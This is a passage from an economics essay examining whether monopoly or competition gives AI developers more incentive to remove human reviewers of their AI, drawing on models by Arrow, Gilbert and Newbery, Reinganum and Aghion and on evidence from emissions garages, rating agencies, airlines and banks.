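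Bova and colleagues find that firms often do better by joining such an agreement, especially when the race is dangerous. But the winner may break its promise, and a company powerful enough to dominate the economy might also be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce the agreement.

The agreement also covers only profits, so a developer that thinks its rival would misuse powerful AI has a reason to build it first, even if it has pledged all of its profits.

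## What a monopolist gains by removing oversight

In most race models, a lone developer is careful because a catastrophe would destroy it too. Everyday oversight is different, because a monopolist that can easily afford human reviewers would still make more money without them. Being able to afford them gives it no reason to keep them. The effect of market concentration therefore depends on how much a monopolist would gain by dropping reviewers, and whether a firm with rivals would gain more. Dropping oversight works much like an invention that cuts costs, and economists have studied the same question about such inventions.

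### The replacement effect

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what a monopolist and an inventor for a competitive industry would each gain from a cheaper way of producing. The incentive is the profit after the change minus the profit before it. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) also centres its theory on this difference.

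In the earlier example, the price is 100 minus total output, and a unit costs 60 to produce with human oversight and 50 without it. A secure monopolist that drops oversight raises its profit from 400 to 625, a gain of 225.

Now suppose that competition among many firms pushes the price down to 60. Together they sell 40 units, and none makes a profit. If one firm alone drops oversight, it can charge just under 60, take every customer and earn about 10 on each of the 40 units, for a total gain of about 400.

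The monopolist gains less partly because it sells less and so saves on fewer units. It was also already making a profit of 400, which the new profit replaces. Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow meant it to apply to monopolists protected by barriers to entry. He counted a temporary monopoly, which a newcomer's invention could end, as closer to competition.

If removing oversight cost nothing, the monopolist and the competitor would both do it. Concentration changes the decision only if removal has a fixed cost between 225 and 400, such as the expense of reorganising the work or the expected loss from a scandal. At a cost of 300, for example, only the competitor would let its reviewers go.

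This works only if the cost is fixed. If a firm instead paid compensation on every unit, it would drop oversight whenever the compensation was less than the 10 it saved per unit, however many rivals it had.

The next table keeps the cost with oversight at 60 and varies how much a firm saves by dropping it.

| Saving per unit | Secure monopolist's gain | Gain of a competitor that alone drops oversight |
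|---|---|---|
| 5 | 106 | 200 |
| 10 | 225 | 400 |
| 20 | 500 | 800 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

As the saving from dropping oversight grows, the competitor always gains more than the monopolist, but the ratio falls from nearly two to one to four to three. The monopolist's own gain grows more than elevenfold. A scandal with an expected cost of 300 would stop the monopolist from dropping oversight when the saving is 10, but not when it is 20. So if AI makes waiting for people increasingly expensive, the replacement effect will restrain a monopolist less and less.

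### What a monopolist has to lose

The replacement effect is stronger if an accident could wipe out the firm's profit. Suppose oversight prevents such an accident, which otherwise happens with probability *p* each year. Without oversight, the monopolist expects a profit of 625 × (1 − *p*), so it keeps its reviewers if *p* is above 36%. The competitor expects 400 × (1 − *p*) if it alone drops oversight and nothing if it keeps oversight, so it drops oversight if *p* is below 100%.

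This is probably the best economic reason to expect caution from a monopolist. It applies only to accidents that hurt the firm itself, and the 36% threshold is very high, though it would be lower for an accident that destroyed many years of profit.

A monopolist also bears more of any damage that layoffs do to its own market. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose workers are also the industry's customers. In one example, replacing a worker who earns 100 saves a firm 70, before the cost of fitting AI into the work, but reduces the industry's sales by 35. A monopolist loses the whole 35, while a firm with nine equal rivals loses 3.5 and the rivals lose the rest. In this example, with very many firms, each automates twice as much of its work as a monopolist would.

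The loss of workers' spending could matter if AI replaced a large part of the workforce. But it gives an AI developer little reason to keep its human reviewers, who spend very little of their pay on its products.

### When rivals can follow

Arrow assumed that the inventor could charge others for using the invention. A developer can't patent the decision to stop using human reviewers, though it might be able to patent a particular automated checker.

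If every firm in the competitive market drops oversight, the price falls to 50 and they all earn nothing again. The first firm's gain of 400 lasts only until the others catch up, and customers end up with the whole saving. But a firm that keeps oversight still pays 60 per unit and can't sell anything at a price of 50, so competition continues to penalize it after the first firm's gain is gone.

A fixed cost of removing oversight might stop other firms from following the first. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this research (Gilbert, 2006), points out that if a second firm's arrival would push the price down to cost, that firm would never recover what it spent on copying the first. The first firm would then be the only one using the cheaper method, even without a patent. This assumes that firms can see what their rivals have done, but a company may not disclose that nobody is checking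 its AI.

The result also depends on how firms compete. In Cournot competition, which the earlier example assumed, a firm with lower costs doesn't capture the whole market. The gains from dropping oversight are then:

| Firms in the market | Gain from dropping oversight first | Gain from dropping it last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 2 | 222 | 178 |
| 3 | 206 | 131 |
| 5 | 181 | 69 |

Here the monopolist gains the most, which reverses Arrow's ranking. A fixed cost of 200 would deter every firm in a market of five from removing oversight, but it would not deter a monopolist. Arrow's conclusion is most likely to hold where a firm with lower costs can quickly serve the whole market, as it might with software.

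The pressure to remove oversight also depends on what a firm would earn by keeping oversight. A monopolist that keeps it forgoes a gain of 225 but still earns 400, whereas a firm that keeps it after four rivals have dropped it forgoes a gain of 69 and earns nothing.

Dropping oversight may also make the product faster, and so change what is being sold. Arrow's argument covers cheaper ways to make the same product. Gilbert explains that a monopolist may gain more than a newcomer from a new product because it can sell the old one alongside it. The model in *Product Innovation Incentives* gives the monopolist the greater incentive if the new product is of higher quality. A monopolist might therefore be especially keen to offer a fast service without human review, if customers consider it better. It might also keep some oversight by selling the supervised version to customers who will pay extra.

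### A monopolist that expects an entrant

A threatened monopolist has more at stake. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery studied a monopolist and a newcomer bidding for a patent on a better technology. The monopolist keeps its monopoly if it wins the patent but has to share the market if it loses.

Suppose only one firm can have the right to operate without oversight. The monopolist earns 625 if it gets the right, but only 100 if the newcomer gets it and enters with a unit cost of 50, so the right is worth 525 to the monopolist. The newcomer would earn 400 with the right, so it would bid no more than that. The monopolist can outbid the newcomer because competition between them would reduce their combined profit from 625 to 500.

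According to Gilbert's survey, this result holds only if the highest bidder is sure to get the patent, there is no other way into the market, and the two firms cannot make a deal afterwards. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if the last condition fails because firms can sell patents, the firm that is better at research wins the race, and either firm may then buy the other's rights.

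No such patent exists for dropping oversight, but the cost of entry can have a similar effect. Suppose a newcomer without oversight must pay a fixed cost to enter. Before subtracting that cost, it would earn 400 against a monopolist that keeps oversight and about 278 against one that has dropped it.

| Newcomer's cost of entry | What the newcomer does | Monopolist's gain from dropping oversight |
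|---|---|---|
| Above 400 | Stays out in either case | 225 |
| Between 278 and 400 | Enters only if the monopolist has kept oversight | 525 |
| Below 278 | Enters in either case | 178 |

A monopolist's motive to remove oversight is more than twice as strong when doing so would keep a newcomer out as when its monopoly is secure. If the newcomer will enter anyway, the motive is weaker than a secure monopolist's, though the monopolist would still give up most of its income by keeping oversight.

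The middle case assumes that a firm needs time to drop oversight. If the monopolist could drop it immediately, a newcomer facing an entry cost of 300 would expect to earn only 278, so it would stay out even while people were still reviewing the monopolist's AI. The monopolist could then keep its reviewers until a competitor entered. But it would need AI that it already trusted to work without them, and a monopolist with such AI may see little reason to keep the reviewers until then.

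### When success is uncertain

A firm can't always choose when its AI becomes good enough to work unsupervised. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum assumed that spending more on research raises a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it, and she reached the opposite conclusion to Gilbert and Newbery. In her model, the monopolist spends less than the newcomer if the invention is drastic, meaning that the old technology can no longer compete with it.

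The example shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the newcomer will succeed if the monopolist doesn't, and suppose again that only one firm can use the new method. With a saving of 40 per unit, the winner earns 1,600 and a careful firm can't sell anything. Succeeding is worth 1,600 to the newcomer but only

1,200 + 400*p*

to the monopolist, which keeps its 400 if nobody succeeds. The monopolist therefore has less reason to hurry unless it is certain that the newcomer will succeed.

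With a saving of 10 per unit, the newcomer gains 400 by succeeding and the monopolist gains

225 + 300*p*

The monopolist now has more to gain once *p* is above 58%. This calculation simplifies Reinganum's model, which follows the race over time, but it is consistent with Gilbert's comment that her result need not hold for smaller improvements. He found plausible numerical examples in which the monopolist spends more than twice as much as the newcomer.

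In Reinganum's model, past research gives a firm no advantage. Gilbert also describes models in which past research does help, and in these the rivals of a firm that is far enough ahead give up, so it can act as if they didn't exist. When success remains uncertain, the leader may relax while its rivals work harder to catch up. A long lead could therefore give an AI developer time for human oversight, but a developer that relied on its lead might lose it.

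### Monopoly without slack

The economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that the threat of entry can discipline a firm that has no competitors. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) defines a contestable market as one that firms can enter without any disadvantage and leave without losing what they spent on entering. An outsider can then "hit and run", undercutting the existing firm for a while and leaving before that firm responds. Even a monopolist therefore can't earn more than a normal profit in such a market, and "any unnecessary cost, like any abnormal profit, constitutes an invitation to entry".

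If the market in the example is contestable, the careful monopolist fails. A newcomer without oversight can undercut any price above 50, and at 50 the monopolist would lose 10 on every unit. The market has the highest possible Herfindahl index, but the monopolist has no spare profit to spend on oversight.

Oversight is a necessary cost if it prevents accidents that the firm would pay for. However, a hit-and-run entrant might leave before an accident happens, or before the victim can sue, and so avoid a cost that the permanent firm has to expect.

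Baumol acknowledged that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. The market for leading AI models is far from it, since a company that fails can't recover most of what it spent on training. Markets for products built on those models are closer, because firms can rent a model instead of training one. Even the only seller of, say, an AI service for dentists might therefore have very little freedom to keep human oversight.

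### When a regulator protects the leader

Governments can keep newcomers out of a market, and this changes what a leading firm gains by cutting costs. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Foarta, Callander and Sugaya, 2021) models two firms and a self-interested policymaker, who can impose a technical standard that only the leader can meet. The leader then has the market to itself and pays the policymaker a share of what the protection is worth.

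How much protection is worth depends on the leader's cost advantage. If the leader's unit cost is 50 and its rival's is 60, protection raises the leader's profit from 400 to 625. If the leader's cost is 20, the rival couldn't sell anything even without protection, so protection is worth nothing. A policymaker who wants to keep collecting payments will therefore let the rival back in before the leader gets too far ahead. The leader expects this and stops cutting costs just before it would lose its protection. Foarta and colleagues call this the reverse Arrow effect, and find that the leader may invest less than a monopolist whose protection is guaranteed.

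A leader in this position might keep its human reviewers because it would lose the market if it became more efficient. This safety would be accidental, since the leader could just as well cut its reviewers and spend less on improvements elsewhere.

Protection can also encourage cost-cutting. If two firms are level, neither can get protection until one moves ahead. In the example, two careful firms earn about 178 each, and the first to drop oversight gains 222. If dropping oversight also wins protection, and the policymaker takes half of the protection's value, the gain rises to 335. Foarta and colleagues call this extra incentive the politically enhanced Arrow effect. In their model, the effect appears when a firm that has been shut out for long enough leaves the market for good.

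A regulator could use the same power to preserve oversight by protecting a firm only while people review its AI. The protected firm would earn 400. If it dropped oversight, it would lose its protection and earn about 278 against an unsupervised rival. So it would keep its reviewers as long as it paid the policymaker less than about 122 for protection.

The regulator would have to remain willing to withdraw the protection. Simmons (2023), in an article for Stanford's business school, cites the American telephone company AT&T, which regulation in 1913 effectively turned into a government-sponsored monopoly for 70 years. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, expects early AI companies to turn market success into political power and lobby for standards that favour their own technology. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021), in *Political Power and Market Power*, provide some evidence for this link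 in other industries, finding that American mergers between 1999 and 2017 were associated with more lobbying. A company with enough political power to win protection may also be able to get the conditions attached to it removed.

### Where AI developers stand

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the models on which other companies rely. None of them is a secure monopolist, and each can drop oversight if the others do, so exclusive rights describe their situation poorly. The Cournot example with three firms fits better. In that example, the first firm to drop oversight gains 206 and the last gains 131.

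If the three companies became one secure company, it would gain 225 by removing its reviewers. A merger would therefore do little to weaken the financial motive for removing them, and might strengthen it slightly. But it would make keeping them less damaging to the company, because a secure monopolist that kept its reviewers would still make a large profit.

Dominance weakens the motive to remove oversight if an accident would put the firm's monopoly profit at risk, or if dropping oversight would end the firm's protection from competition. It strengthens the motive if the firm could keep a newcomer out by removing oversight to cut its costs, and waiting until the newcomer arrives would be too late. A developer a few months ahead of a well-funded challenger may be in roughly that position.

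## Whether the pressure is greatest between monopoly and full competition

Arrow compared an industry with one firm to an industry with many, but most industries lie somewhere in between. Aghion and colleagues studied British industries with different levels of competition and found that firms innovated most when competition was moderate and less when it was weaker or stronger. If the pressure to remove human oversight follows the same pattern, mergers in a highly competitive industry could increase that pressure.

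### Patents and profit margins in Britain

Aghion and colleagues studied 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' American patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as one minus the share of sales left as profit after the cost of capital. They used this share in place of the Lerner index, which is based on the gap between price and marginal cost. A competition value of 1 means that firms earn only enough to cover their costs. Averaging the firms in each industry gave 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year.

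Competition ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, with a median of 0.95, which corresponds to a profit margin of 5%. After allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year, the researchers found that the average firm's patents were proportional to

*e*^(387.5*c* − 204.6*c*²)

where *c* is competition. This curve peaks at about 0.947, close to the median industry. Compared with the peak, it predicts about 70% fewer patents at the least competitive end of the range and 31% fewer at the most competitive end.

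A successful innovation can reduce competition by putting one firm ahead, so a pattern like this doesn't show that competition affects innovation. Aghion and colleagues therefore used policy changes that altered competition for other reasons: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European Single Market, and remedies that Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission imposed on particular industries. These changes reached different industries in different years. When the researchers used them to correct for innovation's effect on competition, the curve hardly changed.

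### Level and unlevel industries

To explain the curve, Aghion and colleagues built a model in which every industry has two firms. Each firm can improve its technology one step at a time, and each step lowers its costs by the same proportion. In a level industry, both firms are on the same step. In an unlevel industry, a leader is one step ahead of a laggard. The gap never widens, because if the leader takes another step, the laggard immediately learns the leader's previous technology. The leader gains nothing from that step, so it doesn't try to take it.

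The leader earns a profit of *π*₁ and the laggard earns nothing. The profit of each firm in a level industry, *π*₀, depends on how hard the two compete. If they undercut each other until the price equals their cost, they earn nothing. If they collude perfectly, each earns half of what a leader would. The model measures competition as

*Δ* = 1 − *π*₀ / *π*₁

which runs from 0.5 for perfect collusion to 1 for full competition.

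The earlier oversight example shows why competition affects the two kinds of industry differently. In that example, the only firm to drop oversight earns about 400. If two careful firms were colluding, each was already earning 200, so the first to drop oversight gains only 200. If they were competing on price, neither was earning a profit, so the first to drop it gains the full 400. Tougher competition therefore gives evenly matched firms more reason to get ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. Like Arrow's replacement effect, it depends on the profit a firm gives up when it innovates.

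The second firm, which still uses human reviewers, now has no customers. If it drops oversight as well and the firms go back to colluding, each will earn about 312. If they compete on price instead, the second firm will still earn nothing, so it has no reason to drop oversight. Economists call this the Schumpeterian effect. Tougher competition lowers the profit a successful innovator can expect, which discourages laggards from catching up.

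### Working through the model

The model extends a theory of growth that helped Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt win half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, which they shared for "the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

A firm that spends *n*²/2 on research has a chance of *n* per unit of time of moving up a step. A laggard has an additional chance, *h*, of catching up for free by copying the leader. Each firm increases its research until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the firm's expected profits. If firms value future profits as highly as present ones, each firm in a level industry chooses *n*₀ so that

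*n*₀²/2 + *hn*₀ = *Δπ*₁

The right-hand side is how much more a leader earns than a firm in a level industry. Easier copying lowers *n*₀, because a lead won't last as long. Solving the equation gives

*n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2*Δπ*₁) − *h*

and the corresponding result for a laggard is

*n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2*π*₁) − *h* − *n*₀

As competition increases, *n*₀ rises and *n*₋₁ falls.

The economy contains many such industries, and they keep changing type. A level industry becomes unlevel when either firm innovates, which happens at a rate of 2*n*₀. An unlevel industry becomes level when the laggard catches up, at a rate of *n*₋₁ + *h*. In the long run, as many industries change in one direction as in the other. Adding the two flows gives total innovation:

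*I* = 4*n*₀(*n*₋₁ + *h*) / (2*n*₀ + *n*₋₁ + *h*)

The next table sets *h* at 0.3 and the leader's profit at 0.5.

| Competition (*Δ*) | Research by each level firm (*n*₀) | Research by a laggard (*n*₋₁) | Share of industries that are unlevel | Total innovation (*I*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.303 | 67% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.238 | 73% | 0.790 |

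As competition increases, total innovation rises and then falls because the mix of industries changes. When competition is weak, level firms have little incentive to get ahead, so more industries stay level, and extra competition speeds up innovation in those industries. When competition is intense, one level firm soon pulls ahead of the other and laggards are slow to catch up, so most industries are unlevel, and extra competition slows innovation in them.

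With these numbers, total innovation is only 2.4% higher at its peak than at its lowest point, so the hump is very shallow. Individual firms' research changes much more from perfect collusion to full competition, rising by 59% for a level firm and falling by 37% for a laggard. Whether a firm is level with its rival therefore affects its behaviour far more than one would guess from the total.

The model also predicts that tougher competition widens the technological gap between firms, and that the curve is higher and steeper in industries with evenly matched firms. Aghion and colleagues found both patterns in the British data, using productivity to measure how far firms were behind the leader.

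### Whether the curve has held up

Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, surveyed the research that followed. They judge that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well", although innovation more often rises with competition than falls. Rachel Griffith also co-wrote the original paper. Studies of France, the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland support the curve. Studies of Sweden and Japan cast doubt on it, and one of Spain found that innovation simply rises with competition.

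The American evidence is mixed. In 2013, Hashmi found that innovation in the United States falls as competition increases, without rising first. Hashmi then changed the model to let a leader get more than one step ahead, and showed that innovation could rise, fall or follow an inverted U depending on how evenly matched the firms were. The British and American results would be compatible if British firms were more evenly matched, but Hashmi offered this as only one possible explanation because the studies also used different kinds of data.

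Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, found an inverted-U relationship between competition, measured by market concentration, and American patenting from 1976 to 2006. They don't claim that concentration caused the pattern. They also estimated a model of the American economy in which growth would be about a fifth slower if large firms faced as much competition from small ones as they did before 1995. This suggests that the United States has been on the falling side of the curve.

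Trade with China gave economists another test of the inverted U. Griffith and Van Reenen describe two studies of firms facing more Chinese imports. These firms took out more patents in 12 European countries but fewer in the United States. The inverted U could explain both results, because European markets were less competitive to begin with. But a curve that rises and then falls can fit almost any pair of results unless researchers know in advance which side of the peak each country is on. Im, Park and Shon (2015) come closer to a proper test. They found that after cuts in import tariffs, American firms' incentive to innovate tended to strengthen where competition had been mild and weaken where it had been intense.

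*Competition Laws and Corporate Innovation*, by Levine, Lin and colleagues, covered 68 countries from 1991 to 2015 and found more patenting where competition laws were stricter. But Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study of American cartels in which firms innovated more while the cartels were operating than after the authorities stopped them.

Detailed studies of single industries are probably more useful for thinking about AI, where a few large firms compete. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, a study of hard-disk manufacturers found that innovation increased when a second firm entered a monopolist's market and again when a third entered, with no clear pattern beyond three. This looks more like a rise to a plateau than an inverted U. But a study of computer processors found that Intel would have innovated about 4% more if its competitor AMD had not existed. Processors last for years, so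 a monopolist has to improve them to persuade existing owners to buy again.

Aghion and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to their British data. Such a curve has to turn downwards eventually, even if innovation really just levels off. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) refitted the same data with a more flexible curve that could keep rising, level off or fall. It still rose and then fell, with a probability of more than 99%.

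However, this result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman says that fitting a separate curve to each industry would not reveal an inverted U. There are also few observations at high levels of competition, so a couple of industries largely determine the falling section. Aghion and colleagues reported that each of the four most innovative industries showed "part or all of an inverted-U shape", but part of an inverted U may be just a rising or falling slope.

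The two effects behind the curve have better support. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested them in a laboratory experiment. Tougher competition led evenly matched firms to invest more in research and laggards to invest less, especially when the game had a short time horizon. It also left fewer industries with evenly matched firms, as the model predicts. Experimenters can set profits directly, so they avoid the problem of measuring competition, but the experiment can't show how common each type of industry is outside the laboratory.

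### What a merger might do to oversight

Suppose firms remove human oversight for the same reasons they innovate. On the British curve, if mergers raised an industry's profit margin from 1% to 5%, the average firm would take out about 45% more patents. The margin would have to rise to almost 10% before patenting fell back to where it started. Consolidating a crowded industry could therefore increase the pressure to remove oversight for some time before relieving it.

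This might happen because a merger leaves more profit for whichever firm gets ahead. *Competition and the value of innovation* (2025) looks at firms whose competitors announced a merger with each other. Patents that these firms received just after the announcement were worth 2.8% more on average. The increase was larger when the merger was more likely to harm competition, and mergers between firms in different lines of business had no such effect. An effect this small suggests that one merger would change the incentive only slightly.

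Which companies merge may matter more than how many remain. At full competition, a firm that is level with its rivals does about three times as much research as a laggard. In Cavenaile and colleagues' model, where leaders can get several steps ahead and continue to innovate, a firm with one large rival tries hardest when it is a single step behind, and makes less effort as it pulls further ahead. If removing oversight works the same way, a merger between the second and third AI developers could increase the pressure by creating an equal to the first. A merger between the first and second might reduce it by leaving the third with little hope of catching up.

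In a 2002 version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues also predicted that pressure from debt may lead firms to innovate more, especially if they have little competition. A monopolist with large loans to repay has less room to relax than one without debts. A dominant AI developer that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might therefore behave more like a firm with competitors, and try to save money on human reviewers.

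### Where the comparison breaks down

Every industry in the model has exactly two firms, so the model covers neither monopolies nor crowded industries. In its least competitive case, two equal firms collude perfectly, but either can still break away from the other. A company that has bought its last competitor has nobody to break away from, so the model can't show what happens to oversight at that point. The prediction about mergers comes from the British profit margins, which reflect the number of competitors only indirectly.

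Profit margins would be a particularly poor guide to competition among AI developers. On Aghion and colleagues' measure, a score of 1 means full competition, but a developer that spent more on training models than it earned from selling them would score above 1 even if it had no rivals.

The assumption that leaders never innovate is also hard to apply to oversight, because it depends on the laggard automatically moving up whenever the leader does. A firm that keeps its reviewers on principle won't dismiss some of them just because the leader has dismissed more. In the example, a leader that had cut its costs from 60 to 50 could double its profit, from 400 to 800, by cutting them to 40 while its rival's costs stayed at 60. The model therefore leaves out what may be a strong reason for a leader to keep removing oversight.

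Rivals that do want to follow can do so quickly. Copying an invention takes research, but a firm can stop reviewing its AI's work as soon as it has an AI it is willing to trust. In the model, this corresponds to a high value of *h*, the laggard's chance of catching up without doing research. The next table shows total innovation for three values of *h*, with the leader's profit still at 0.5.

| Ease of copying (*h*) | *Δ* = 0.5 | *Δ* = 0.725 | *Δ* = 1 |
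|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.773 | 0.753 | 0.717 |
| 0.3 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.790 |
| 0.6 | 0.752 | 0.843 | 0.888 |

The inverted U appears only when *h* is between about 0.14 and 0.47. At lower values, where copying is harder, innovation falls steadily as competition increases. At higher values, where copying is easier, innovation rises all the way to full competition, because laggards soon catch up and firms in most industries are level much of the time. So if competitors can easily match a firm that drops oversight, the model gives no reason to fear that a merger would increase the pressure to drop it, because less competition always reduces that pressure.

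Very easy copying weakens the pressure in a different way, because going first gains a company little. At full competition, raising *h* from 0.3 to 2 cuts a level firm's research from 0.74 to 0.24. Secrecy has the opposite effect, since a company that hides how little its staff check its AI may keep its cost advantage for longer, which corresponds to a lower *h*.

Even on the falling side of the curve, slower innovation would not mean more human supervision. Innovation slows there because laggards stop trying to catch up. In the oversight example, the laggard is the firm that still has human reviewers, and it has lost all its customers to a firm that has none. The share of industries in this condition rises with competition, from 58% to 73% in the first of the two tables. A real laggard would also run out of money. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, the Spanish study added the threat of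 bankruptcy to the model and found that it gives laggards a reason to innovate. That threat would push the firm with human reviewers to drop oversight too.

A firm can also keep innovating indefinitely, but it can remove oversight only until none is left. Suppose it takes ten steps to go from human approval of every action to no human approval. With *h* at 0.3, the leading firms in the model would take those ten steps in 25.5 units of time under perfect collusion, 24.9 at the peak of the curve and 25.3 under full competition. With these numbers, the level of competition makes almost no difference to when oversight disappears. For it to matter more, the curve would have to be steeper, like the one in the British data, or something would have to make firms stop before the last step.

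Finally, patents are a poor substitute for data on delegation to AI. Patents record inventions, and a company can stop checking its AI's work without inventing anything. The closest equivalent in research on innovation is probably a process innovation, a cheaper or faster way of making an existing product. Davison (2025), in *More Competition, Better Products*, studied how firms responded when large tariff cuts exposed them to foreign competition. They patented more new products but, on average, not more processes. However, firms that were already large and productive did more process innovation. If dropping human oversight is like a process innovation, tougher competition may have little effect on the average firm that uses AI and a larger one on the leading developers.

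## Whether protected firms spend their slack on safety

Economists have not yet been able to observe a monopolist deciding whether to keep human oversight of its AI. But many have compared protected firms with firms facing more competition in industries where carelessness can cause deaths or financial losses, such as aviation, banking and medicine. Protected firms were more careful in some of these industries and less careful in others. The difference seems to depend largely on who is harmed by a mistake and whether anyone notices it.

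### Inspectors whose customers can leave

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and those who left also took their repair business elsewhere.

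Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for age, mileage, make and model. The effect is small, since 93% of cars passed anyway, but several checks suggest that it reflects cheating. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

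Bennett and colleagues estimate that vehicles would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had had a competitor nearby. They caution that they can't prove causation, because the number of competitors in a neighbourhood isn't random.

Strictness cost the isolated garages very little, though, because they charged the same fee whatever the result and the driver had no other garage nearby. They were therefore not spending slack on safety, whereas an AI developer has to pay for every hour its people spend on review.

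Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. They judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than others. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

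Where Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Company accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not simply become harder to foresee. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, and that competition reduced those profits.

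This result is less certain than the one from the garages. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

Manufacturers may cheat under competition too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' on-road emissions with the legal standards. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer, measured partly by how many similar models buyers could choose from.

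Garages and rating agencies resemble the outside evaluators of AI more than AI developers. Developers that can choose among competing evaluators can look for a lenient one, as drivers do with garages. The remedy need not be a single evaluator. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less, even though the number of auditing firms had not changed.

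### Airlines with thin profits

If firms spend their slack on safety, an airline should have fewer accidents after a profitable year. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs), because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens.

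An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had an accident rate about 7.4% lower. For a typical airline in the 1980s, this would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. That comparison also makes it less likely that the result is explained by some airlines having good managers who achieve both profits and safety.

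The link between profit and safety seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in Rose's sample, and Rose found no clear link among the largest. One possible reason is that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watches the largest airlines more closely and leaves them less freedom to vary their spending on safety. Another is that large airlines could already afford what they needed. Either way, the finding counts against the case for dominance, because extra profit appears to have helped firms that were short of money, which dominant firms usually aren't.

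The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to much more competition. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. The FAA continued to regulate safety, so every airline still had to obey the same safety rules while it competed on price.

According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below recent levels. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal. Managers who are close to a profit target may cut safety spending a little to reach it, perhaps without fully admitting it to themselves. A very profitable AI developer could likewise cut spending on its reviewers if it had promised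 investors even larger profits.

Workplace injuries provide more direct evidence that a firm's finances affect safety. In 2016, Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates at American companies rose with their debts and when their cash flow unexpectedly fell, and declined when they unexpectedly had more cash. So firms seem to spend some of their slack on safety, at least for their own workers, whose injuries cost them money.

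### Banks with something to lose

A bank's charter value is what its protected position is worth, in other words the unusually high profits it can expect as long as it stays open. Suppose a bank can earn 5 safely, or take a gamble that earns 15 half of the time and bankrupts it the other half. If it goes bankrupt, an insurer repays the depositors and the owners lose only the charter value, *V*. The safe choice is worth 5 + *V* to the owners and the gamble is worth

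(15 + *V*) / 2

The bank gambles if its charter value, *V*, is below 5. Competition that reduces *V* from 8 to 2 would therefore make a careful bank gamble, even though the gamble itself has not changed.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for most of fifty years but ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley's 1988 working paper covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their value in its accounts. Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, report that this ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. Banks took more risks as charter values fell.

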